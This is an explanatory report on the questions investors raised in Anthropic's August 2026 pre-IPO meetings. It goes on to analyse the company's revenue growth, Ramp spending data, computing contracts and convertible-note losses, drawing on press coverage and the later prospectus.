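# Investor concerns Anthropic addressed in its August 2026 pre-IPO meetings

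## How the August 2026 meetings worked and what was asked

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, met privately with large investors to find out whether they would buy its shares. It was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, and newspapers expected it to be one of the largest ever. Investors asked about cheaper Chinese models, the company's quarrel with the Trump administration and the resistance to data centers across the United States, and Anthropic's executives tried to reassure them. There is no public transcript, and the only accounts come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, so much of what is known about the meetings depends on which newspaper reported it.

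### The company and its path to the meetings

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now chief executive and president. The San Francisco firm describes itself as an AI safety and research company. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

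Claude is a family of large language models, programs that read and write text and computer code. Anyone can chat with it, but Anthropic depends on businesses, which pay more than ordinary users. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. Axios considered this the company's greatest strength, but also a possible weakness if firms rebel against their AI bills. One product behind the growth is Claude Code, an agent that does programming work. Its revenue was running at $2.5 billion a year by February, the Miami Herald's *Anthropic just made a move that changes the AI investing story* reported. Anthropic had not widely released another model, Mythos, by June, but selected partners were using it to find and fix security holes, according to Tom's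 Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

Coverage of the offering uses two measures of sales that differ widely. Revenue is what a company earned over a given period. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion by the end of July, while its preliminary second-quarter revenue was a little over $11.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026). Four quarters at that level would total about $46 billion. Both figures can be right, because a company growing this fast earns much more in its latest month than in an average month of the previous quarter.

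Operating profit is revenue less the costs of running the business, while net profit also counts interest, taxes and accounting gains or losses. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter on an "adjusted" basis, which leaves out some costs. For all of 2025, it had a net loss of almost $42 billion.

Private investors had repriced the company twice in the months before the August meetings. In February it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and on May 28 it announced another $65 billion at $965 billion, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism* recounts. Some newspapers gave the May valuation as $900 billion, which excludes the $65 billion of new money. The August coverage also gave two valuations for OpenAI, $852 billion and $730 billion, which differ by the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March.

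On June 1 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Form S-1 contains the prospectus, which sets out a company's finances and its "risk factors", the dangers to the business that buyers should know about. The announcement gave no price or number of shares and did not commit the company to going ahead. Since July 2017 the SEC has accepted drafts for nonpublic review from companies of every size, under the policy in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). A company that uses this process must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before the road show, the formal tour on which it markets the shares.

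In mid-July, *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were scheduling meetings between Anthropic's executives and prospective investors for the following weeks. The banks wanted to learn what price investors would accept, what worried them and whether there was enough demand for a deal of this size. At that point, the target date for the IPO was October.

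### What the law allows in such a meeting

Section 5 of the US Securities Act of 1933 generally bars a company from offering its shares, in speech or in writing, before it files a registration statement. The SEC's guide *Quiet Period* explains that regulators and courts interpret "offer" broadly enough to include communications that might only raise public interest in the company. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping".

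Anthropic's June submission did not lift the ban, because SEC staff do not count a confidential draft as a filing for this purpose (*Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements*, 2024). Throughout August, Anthropic therefore needed an exemption to discuss its shares with anyone.

That exemption is Rule 163B, which the regulator adopted in the SEC's *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019). Smaller "emerging growth companies" already had the right to test the waters, meaning to gauge investors' interest before committing to an offering. The ceiling for that status was $1.07 billion of annual revenue when the SEC wrote the rule, and Anthropic had taken in $787 million in one quarter of 2025 alone. Rule 163B gave the same right to companies of any size. A meeting under it runs roughly like this:

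1. The company or its bankers check who is coming. They may invite only "qualified institutional buyers", which in general means institutions that own and invest at least $100 million in securities of unrelated companies, and other institutions that meet the SEC's definition of an accredited investor. Private individuals stay outside, however rich they are. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in Ropes & Gray's *Communications During an IPO*, suggests getting each investor to confirm its status in a signed confidentiality agreement.
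2. Executives present the business and take questions. The rule permits documents as well as speech, and nobody has to file them or attach warnings. Ropes & Gray nevertheless advise clients to keep to speech, to vet it beforehand and to collect any papers at the end.
3. Whatever the executives tell investors counts as an offer. Buyers can later sue over a material falsehood or a misleading omission, and the anti-fraud laws apply too.
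4. While reviewing the draft prospectus, SEC staff ask to see the materials from the meetings.
5. If the company goes ahead, it publishes the prospectus, and the investors can hold it against what they heard.

The rule doesn't limit how much detail an executive may give, but liability and the prospectus that has to follow encourage general answers. The SEC originally wrote that statements in these meetings "must not conflict" with material information in the registration statement. After objections, it called this guidance rather than a condition of the exemption, but warned that a material conflict could raise liability problems. A finance chief who gave a precise estimate in August of what a data center shortage would cost might have to defend that number in October. Saying that the company concentrates on building the best models carries much less risk. The penalties for gun-jumping also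 encourage general answers. According to Ropes & Gray, the SEC can delay an offering, and some or all buyers may gain the right to their money back even if nobody told them anything false.

The public learns very little from this arrangement. The advocacy group Better Markets had asked the SEC to make companies file their testing-the-waters materials once they registered an offering. The SEC declined, partly because the most substantive exchanges are often spoken and a filing would miss them. When Anthropic filed publicly, it also had to release its earlier drafts of the registration statement, so readers can trace how the written disclosures changed, but there is no comparable record of Rao's answers in August.

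### Who reported what

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, led the meetings. Soon after joining Anthropic in 2024, he began pushing it to sign up several chip providers and cloud companies, according to a profile by Muppidi, Pau and Weinberg in The Information. Questions about computing supply therefore went to the executive who had argued for using several suppliers. The reports mention other executives but do not name them or the investors.

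The Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account of the questions. According to its sources, investors had pressed executives in the weeks before the story ran about cheap Chinese models, tensions with the Trump administration and local opposition to data centers, and about how each might affect growth. The story was out by the evening of August 10 in New York. 凤凰网科技's *消息称Anthropic最快9月上市 向投资者淡化模型竞争等挑战* (2026), from the technology desk of the news portal ifeng, summarized it in detail in Chinese that same evening, which was the morning of August 11 in Beijing. The Currency carried the Journal story's opening lines, in which Anthropic offers investors "assurances about its rapid pace of growth".

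According to the Journal's sources, executives played down the effect of Chinese competition in their answers and said the company was concentrating on the most advanced models. They also told some investors that Anthropic planned to expand in healthcare and biology, and that this work would help ease hostility toward AI.

A third statement may not come from the meetings. PYMNTS, summarizing the Journal in English, attributed to the company the view that most users want the best model available. The longer summary by 凤凰网科技 attributes it to public remarks by Dario Amodei and other American AI leaders. It is safer to treat it as a public argument that matches the private one.

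On August 13, CNBC gave a blander account of the meetings. It reported that Rao was holding high-level conversations about Anthropic's models, market position and management, and that valuation had not been discussed. *Anthropic Has Filed For An IPO* (2026), published by International Business Times, brought this account to a wider audience. CNBC's account need not contradict the Journal's, because CNBC was describing what Anthropic came to present, while the Journal was describing what investors wanted to know.

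A week later, CNBC reported more questions from investors. According to *报道：Anthropic的IPO招股书将把AI反弹情绪列为风险因素*, a summary from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, investors at testing-the-waters meetings in San Francisco repeatedly asked Rao about competition, pressure on profit margins from open-source models, and what would happen if data center construction slowed. (Most such models are more strictly called open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run them.) CNBC's sources also expected the prospectus to list public hostility to AI and data centers as a risk factor. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* described this as remarkable and contrasted it with the SpaceX prospectus, which had no comparable passage on opposition to AI itself. The summaries of CNBC's report give no answers from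 Rao.

Bloomberg's August 20 article dealt mostly with the size of the deal and the high cost of building frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. The New York Times reported on August 21 that Anthropic's executives expected continued improvements in their models to let the company keep charging a premium, according to *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, Wealth Professional's summary of several August reports. The summary does not say that the executives made this argument in the investor meetings. It also cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had told investors it would probably be profitable again in the third quarter.

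The Journal and CNBC both reported investor concerns about competition from cheaper models and about data centers. The Journal's data center questions were about local opposition, while CNBC's were about the consequences of a slowdown in building. Only the Journal reported concern about tension with the Trump administration. The accounts describe investors as worried that growth would suffer, but none includes a direct question about how much Anthropic spends.

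The evidence for questions about regulation and AI safety is even thinner, since none of these accounts includes one. The evidence that investors cared about these subjects comes from outside the meetings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), written in June, listed a possible executive order on AI and new proposals from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to search the prospectus for safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and to ask whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. Investors may well have raised both subjects with Rao, and a question about the Trump administration could hardly have avoided regulation, but this is inference.

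Anthropic declined to comment or did not respond to several outlets. Ropes & Gray advises any company at this stage to do this, so the silence is not evidence for or against the reports.

### Did anyone mention $2 trillion?

The reports seem to conflict on valuation. CNBC reported on August 13 that the meetings had not covered it, and Bloomberg reported a week later that Rao's briefings had "skirted the question of valuation". The New York Times then reported, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, that Anthropic's bankers had told potential investors the company could seek more than $100 billion at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. Malay Mail (2026) carried both the Bloomberg and Times accounts in one article without reconciling them.

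These accounts can all be true if different people were talking. CNBC and Bloomberg described meetings that Rao led, and the Times described what bankers told investors, possibly in separate conversations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* summarizes a Financial Times report that the projections came from investors' own financial models and that Anthropic's senior executives had not set a target even in private.

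Investors could arrive at such a number on their own. One of them told the Financial Times that 30 times revenue would be an "incredibly low" multiple for a business growing this quickly. Thirty times the July run rate of $65 billion is $1.95 trillion. Wang reported for Reuters on August 14, in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, that bankers and investors were also applying multiples to projected revenue, and that Anthropic was projecting $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. A $2 trillion valuation would be about ten times that.

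Most likely, Rao left price out of his presentations and the bankers repeated a figure already in circulation. It is unclear whether Anthropic approved it. The law also distinguishes the company from its bankers less sharply than newspapers do, because Rule 163B treats an underwriter authorized to act for the company much like the company itself. If the bankers spoke with that authority, their $2 trillion figure was part of Anthropic's testing-the-waters communications.

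### The timetable

The Journal's sources expected the IPO in September or early October. Bloomberg's sources expected a public filing as soon as the end of August, while The Information's *What Anthropic's IPO Investors Want to Know* expected one after Labor Day, September 7. Under the 15-day rule, even a filing on August 31 would have delayed the road show until mid-September, leaving little time for a September IPO.

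Anthropic in fact filed on October 26, the day PBS News published *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* reported that trading had moved to November. Investors waited eleven weeks after the Journal's story for the first prospectus they could check Anthropic's answers against.

| Concern | Reported question | Reported answer |
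|---|---|---|
| Growth | The Journal: what Chinese models, tensions with Trump and data center opposition could do to it | The Journal: assurances about the rapid pace of growth |
| Spending and computing supply | CNBC: what happens if data center construction slows | None reported |
| Cheaper models | The Journal: the effect of Chinese models. CNBC: competition and margin pressure from open models | The Journal: executives played down Chinese competition and stressed their focus on the most advanced models |
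| Trump administration | The Journal: the effect of the tensions on growth | None reported |
| New laws and rules | None reported | None reported |
| AI safety | None reported | None reported |
| Public opposition | The Journal: the effect of resistance to data centers | The Journal: work in healthcare and biology should ease hostility to AI |
| Valuation | None reported | Bloomberg: Rao's briefings avoided it. The Times: bankers mentioned about $2 trillion |

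## Whether revenue could keep growing

Strong figures supported Anthropic's executives when they assured investors in August about the pace of growth. The company's revenue run rate had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July. It was $14 billion in February, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to *Anthropic*, a research note for the data firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). Salesforce, one of the biggest sellers of business software, took about 24 years to reach $30 billion.

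Quarterly revenue more than doubled, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, to $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic had projected $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, so it beat its forecast by about 6%.

The figures available in August already showed percentage growth slowing, though. The run rate grew by about 39% a month from December to May and about 18% a month from May to July. Growth in dollars had not slowed yet, averaging $7.6 billion a month in the first period and $9 billion a month in the second. Some investors had still hoped for more. The most optimistic had predicted a July run rate above $80 billion, according to 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, an account of a Financial Times story for the news service 华尔街见闻.

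### Where the money came from

The October prospectus put Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from business customers on consumption-based fees. They pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word, for both what Claude reads and what it writes. Programming uses a lot of tokens because an agent such as Claude Code repeatedly reads files, writes changes, runs tests and reads the results. Rolfes credited Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding in June.

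Because customers pay by use, Anthropic's revenue can fall as fast as it rises. A customer whose programmers use Claude more pays more the next month without signing anything, which helps explain how revenue could more than double in a quarter. Kahn reports that the contracts also let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, meaning signed sales it has yet to deliver. That is less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. Anthropic has been trying to lock in more revenue by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

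In August, it was hard to tell how much Anthropic depended on a few big customers. Rolfes counted more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year, about twice as many as two months earlier. Anthropic had also told investors that 6,000 customers spent at least $100,000 a year, a figure that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, took from the Financial Times story. Neither count reveals much about how much the largest customers spent. A thousand customers paying exactly $1 million would bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the run rate in May, so most of the revenue must have come from customers paying far more than $1 million or from a great many paying less.

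Anthropic may depend on a group of similar companies even if no single customer is critical to its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), a later analysis of the prospectus, concluded that customer concentration was "not a major issue". But *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), also published later, reported that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, these are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Many of them would probably cut back together if venture funding became scarce.

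Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and resell Claude to their cloud customers. Rolfes estimated in June that related-party revenue from the two might be 15% to 30% of Anthropic's total. Anthropic reports cloud resales on a gross basis, counting everything the end customer pays, including the part the cloud company keeps. In an interview with Morningstar, Rolfes contrasted this with OpenAI, which first subtracts Microsoft's 20% share. On $100 of customer payments, OpenAI would report $80 and Anthropic $100. Gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it should have little effect on the growth rate unless the share of Claude sales made through resellers changes.

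### Doubts about AI bills

On the day Anthropic announced its confidential submission in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that companies' worry about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios quoted him in a story about businesses alarmed by their AI bills. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, and called this a risk to watch. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%.

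Axios also repeated a consultant's story about a client, a chief financial officer, who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is hard to believe because Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter and well under half that in the first, so the mistake would have been at least an eighth of a month's sales. The Bain survey is better evidence, but it is about savings, and a company may also buy AI to build more products with the same staff.

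Neither source could tell investors whether customers were actually spending less. For that they turned to Ramp.

### What Ramp measured

Ramp provides corporate cards and a bill-payment service, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay and how much. Its AI Index covers more than 70,000 American firms. These are a small part of American business and tend to be smaller companies, as 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) explains, so the index provides little evidence about the largest corporations and none about customers abroad. It also misses some AI that firms buy as part of larger software packages, which mainly affects Google's figures.

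In July, 43.5% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic for something, compared with 39.7% for OpenAI. But Fable 5, the largest and most expensive Claude model, was struggling. Released in early June, it had stalled by late August at about 11% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's tools. Opus 5, a cheaper Claude model released in late July, had already overtaken it. OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also cheaper, and in July businesses spent only about three quarters as much on Fable 5 as on Sol.

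Willison copied out Ramp's breakdown for July, in which Fable 5 had a share of 8.0% and an older model, Opus 4.8, had 28.0%. The ten models listed add up to only 63%, so the 8% and the 11% may not have the same base. Opus 5 had 3.5%, but it only came out on July 24. If spending was even across the month, 3.5% in eight days corresponds to almost 14% for a full month, which would put Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 from its first week.

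The true figure for Fable 5 may have been even lower. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Kharazian warned that the sample behind the estimate contained more technology firms than usual, and those firms are the most likely to want the best model.

Analysts and Anthropic's own investors told the Financial Times that the main reason was price. Older models were also good enough for most work. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has put close to $1 billion into Anthropic. But Fable 5 had an unusually bad start. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw it in June, it returned on July 1, and its price changed several times that month. Kharazian also said data-retention rules put customers off. Fable 5 has had only seven weeks of uninterrupted sales, and its price has been unstable, so it is a poor test of what businesses will pay for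 the best AI.

A customer who moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5 pays less per token but stays with Anthropic. Kharazian found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that open-source and Chinese models did not drive the spending trends. Ramp's August figures were therefore mostly a reason to worry about prices, and gave little sign that Anthropic was losing customers.

### The answer about premium prices

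According to Wealth Professional, Anthropic's executives argued that better models would let the company keep charging a premium. Some later evidence supports them. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar, so customers switch to new models quickly. Businesses were also still paying for high-end AI. In Ramp's data for October, the top American models (Opus, Fable, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% a month earlier.

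However, a new model can also be cheaper, as Opus 5 was, and prices were falling. The average price of a million tokens across Ramp's customers dropped 21% in one month in the autumn. After a drop like that, customers have to buy about 27% more tokens to keep spending level. Anthropic disclosed that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, and growth about 52% instead of 47%. They therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown, at least if the $600 million captures most of the effect of falling prices. It may leave out revenue lost when customers chose a cheaper model.

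The executives were right that customers would keep paying for new models, but they had less evidence that customers would pay extra for the best one.

### The third quarter

After defending a growth forecast in August, Anthropic gave investors newer figures at a private meeting in San Francisco on October 14. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up about 45% from the previous quarter, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The newspaper's source did not say whether this was gross or net revenue. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that some attendees left expecting Anthropic to restrain its valuation target. Its later article, *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, describes Rao and other executives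 briefing major investors in October, partly to "assuage concerns" about slowing growth.

The amended prospectus of November 2 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, more than twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% from the previous quarter, after growing about 144% in the second quarter. The first-quarter figure below is the prospectus's half-year total minus second-quarter revenue, and is slightly lower than the Journal's number.

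| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Gain on previous quarter | Growth | Average month times twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | | | $19 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.9 billion | 144% | $46 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% | $68 billion |

The last column allows a comparison with the run rates from the summer. May's run rate of $47 billion almost matches twelve times the average monthly revenue in the second quarter. This is expected if run rate means a month's revenue times twelve, since May is the middle month of that quarter, and it suggests that the run rates accurately reflected revenue.

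Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts July's run rate of $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month. Revenue for the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month, only about 5% more. If July's revenue really was $5.4 billion, August and September together brought in $11.6 billion, which means that growth slowed to about 4.5% a month, from 18% a month between May and July.

But this depends on what Anthropic meant by run rate, which is not a standard accounting measure. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that companies usually annualize recent revenue but sometimes annualize recent bookings. If $65 billion was the pace in the last days of July, and it had climbed evenly from about $50 billion at the start of June, then July brought in about $5.1 billion. That would leave $11.9 billion for the next two months and put growth nearer 10% a month. Growth slowed after July on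 either reading, but only the first makes it look almost like a stall. July was also an unusual month to start from, because Fable 5 came back on the 1st and Opus 5 came out on the 24th. Some of July's jump may have been business that the withdrawal had delayed from June.

Reported run rates can also be wrong. Wheatley notes that a week before the October meeting, the Financial Times cut its figure for OpenAI's run rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion because of a miscalculation, and technology shares fell.

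### Percentages and dollars

Most of the fall in quarterly growth from 144% to 47% came from measuring growth against a larger base, because revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. If Anthropic had added $6.9 billion again in the third quarter, as it did in the second, growth would still have dropped to about 59%. That accounts for 85 of the 97 percentage points. The other 12 reflect a real slowdown, as the gain shrank by about a fifth, to $5.4 billion.

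Anthropic's revenue growth rate will keep falling even if business stays good. If the company adds $5.4 billion every quarter, it will grow by 32% in the next quarter, then by 24%, then by 19%. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* argued in October that the company had waited too long to list. Anthropic might well have found more eager buyers when its latest growth figure was 144%, but those buyers would have seen growth fall soon afterwards.

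Anthropic's growth could slow somewhat further and the company would still meet its reported 2028 revenue projection of $190 billion to $200 billion. Starting from $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach the middle of that range by adding about $4.2 billion every quarter. Adding $5.4 billion every quarter would bring 2028 revenue to about $230 billion. The company has also outpaced outside estimates before. In June, Rolfes expected revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion for all of 2026, and Anthropic had taken in about $33 billion by the end of September. Another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to $50 billion.

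Ramp's October data are the main reason to doubt that the gains will last. Kharazian found that businesses' spending on Anthropic's tokens rose only 0.5% from September, while adding $4.2 billion in the fourth quarter would require growth of about 25% over the third. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending had fallen since the summer. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8% to 13.3% since June, but Kharazian expects those teams to choose fast, cheap models. But Anthropic's share of businesses had risen slightly to 44.8%, and the heaviest-spending 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October, up from $7,400 in July.

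One month of data from mostly smaller American firms is too little to show whether Anthropic's revenue can keep growing. Ramp's figures also vary a lot from month to month. For example, spending per employee among the top 1% rose by about half between June and July. But if Anthropic's total sales grew as slowly as its token sales to Ramp's customers did in October, the company would add less than $300 million in sales a quarter.

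## Whether Anthropic could pay for its computing

If customers cut back on Claude, Anthropic's revenue could fall within weeks, but it would still owe suppliers for computers it had reserved years earlier. Nobody has reported that Rao addressed this concern in August. According to Augment, when Anthropic forecast its first operating profit, $559 million for the second quarter, it warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable because computing commitments were coming due. By late August, Anthropic was reportedly telling them to expect another profit in the third quarter.

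Anthropic beat the forecast in the second quarter, with an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion.

### Where the money went

Anthropic needs computers to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. It signs contracts for capacity years in advance, but most of that spending is not counted in its costs until the supplier delivers.

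Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of that, so most of the rest presumably went to training and research. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure alone. That is more than the total, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.)

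Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If $2.4 billion was the whole direct cost, Anthropic's gross margin in the first half was about 85%. In June, PitchBook (2026) had estimated only about 44% for the second quarter. The two figures probably count different costs, because subtracting all computing, including training, leaves 45% of first-half revenue. The lower figure is a better guide to what Anthropic can spend on everything else, because its customers switch to new models so quickly that it has to keep training to retain them. Investors who think of training as a one-off investment will prefer the higher figure.

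The table combines figures from the October prospectus and the November amendment, with the first quarter again worked out by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | profit of $974 million |
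| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $2.0 billion of noncash charges for matching donations. The other was $5.0 billion of computing, half its computing costs for the quarter, that it rented at short notice for much more than it paid under its multi-year contracts. If this short-notice computing had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit.

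Whether the August statement about profit came true depends on the measure. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was positive, though it fell from 19% to 15%, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). The company lost money under ordinary accounting, however. It isn't clear which measure Anthropic meant.

### How a rising valuation creates a loss

The net losses are much larger than the operating losses, and they have little to do with computing.

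| Period | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | more than $8 billion | almost $42 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In a simplified example with invented terms, the loss arises like this:

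1. An investor lends the company $1 billion and may convert the loan into shares at $10 each, which would be 100 million shares.
2. The company records the note as a debt. Each quarter it updates the figure to what the note would be worth if someone sold it.
3. A new funding round values the shares at $24. The right to 100 million of them is now worth $2.4 billion, so the note is worth about that too.
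4. The recorded debt has grown by $1.4 billion. The company reports the increase as a loss, below the operating result, although it has paid nobody anything.
5. The investor converts. The debt disappears, and later rises in the share price no longer cause losses.

A rise from $10 to $24 is about proportional to the rise in Anthropic's valuation between February and May, from $380 billion to $900 billion before new investment. The company's paper losses grew as its valuation rose.

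The holder of a note records a gain when the issuer records a loss. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter. The notes' values are estimates, and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

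Anthropic's bank balance confirms that little of this was cash spent. Its net losses from January 2025 to June 2026 totaled about $123 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz therefore called the company profitable and treated the notes as effectively converted.

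That goes slightly too far. Anthropic still had an operating loss in the first half, and the charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, since noteholders get valuable shares at an old, low price. But the other shareholders bear that cost by owning a smaller share of the company, which doesn't affect whether Anthropic can pay Amazon or Google.

### Ordering before anyone knows the demand

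Data centers and their chips take years to build, so Anthropic has to order capacity long before it knows how much its customers will use Claude. If it orders too much, it pays for idle machines, and if it orders too little, it must limit how much customers can use, turn some away or rent more capacity at short notice.

Suppose a company has revenue of $20 billion and expects it to triple every year. Each year it spends half of its expected revenue on computing, which it orders in advance, and $10 billion on everything else. Revenue does triple every year, but the growth starts a year later than expected.

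| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Computing ordered | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit if the forecast is right | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Actual revenue, one year late | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Actual profit | 0 | −20 | −40 |

The company expected to make $100 billion over three years but loses $60 billion, even though every customer in the forecast eventually arrives. If it had ordered for the slower growth and demand had come on time, it would have made $20 billion and missed out on $80 billion, but it would have survived without having to find any money.

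Fast growth makes the delay so expensive. If the same company expected to grow 50% a year instead of 200%, it would lose only $7.5 billion from a one-year delay. A mature business loses little when its forecast is off by a year, but Anthropic's revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year.

Dario Amodei made this argument publicly in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company that bought enough computing for $1 trillion of yearly revenue but took in only $800 billion could not avoid bankruptcy. Daniela Amodei told CNBC in January that Anthropic tried to do more with less than its rivals. Rao described the April deal with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom as part of a disciplined approach to adding capacity. Fortune (2026) also quoted a remark, apparently by Dario Amodei, about preferring "the largest revenue" to "the largest data center".

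For a while, Anthropic was cautious and ordered too little computing. As a result, it had to spend $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity and had its only operating loss since the spring. Investors were worried about the opposite problem, that Anthropic would buy more capacity than it could use. After the shortage, it signed a very large number of computing contracts.

### The main contracts

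Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, which gives Anthropic some protection against construction delays but none against weak demand.

| Supplier | Size | Terms |
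|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Anthropic pays even for capacity it does not use |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Runs through April 2036; Anthropic pays even for capacity it does not use |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Anthropic pays even for capacity it does not use |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Runs through 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
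| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Leases on chips |

The end date for Amazon comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon's contract covers up to five gigawatts of new capacity, and Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom covers another five, according to the May funding announcement on the site of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Broadcom is to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of that second five from 2027 to 2031, according to InterCapital.

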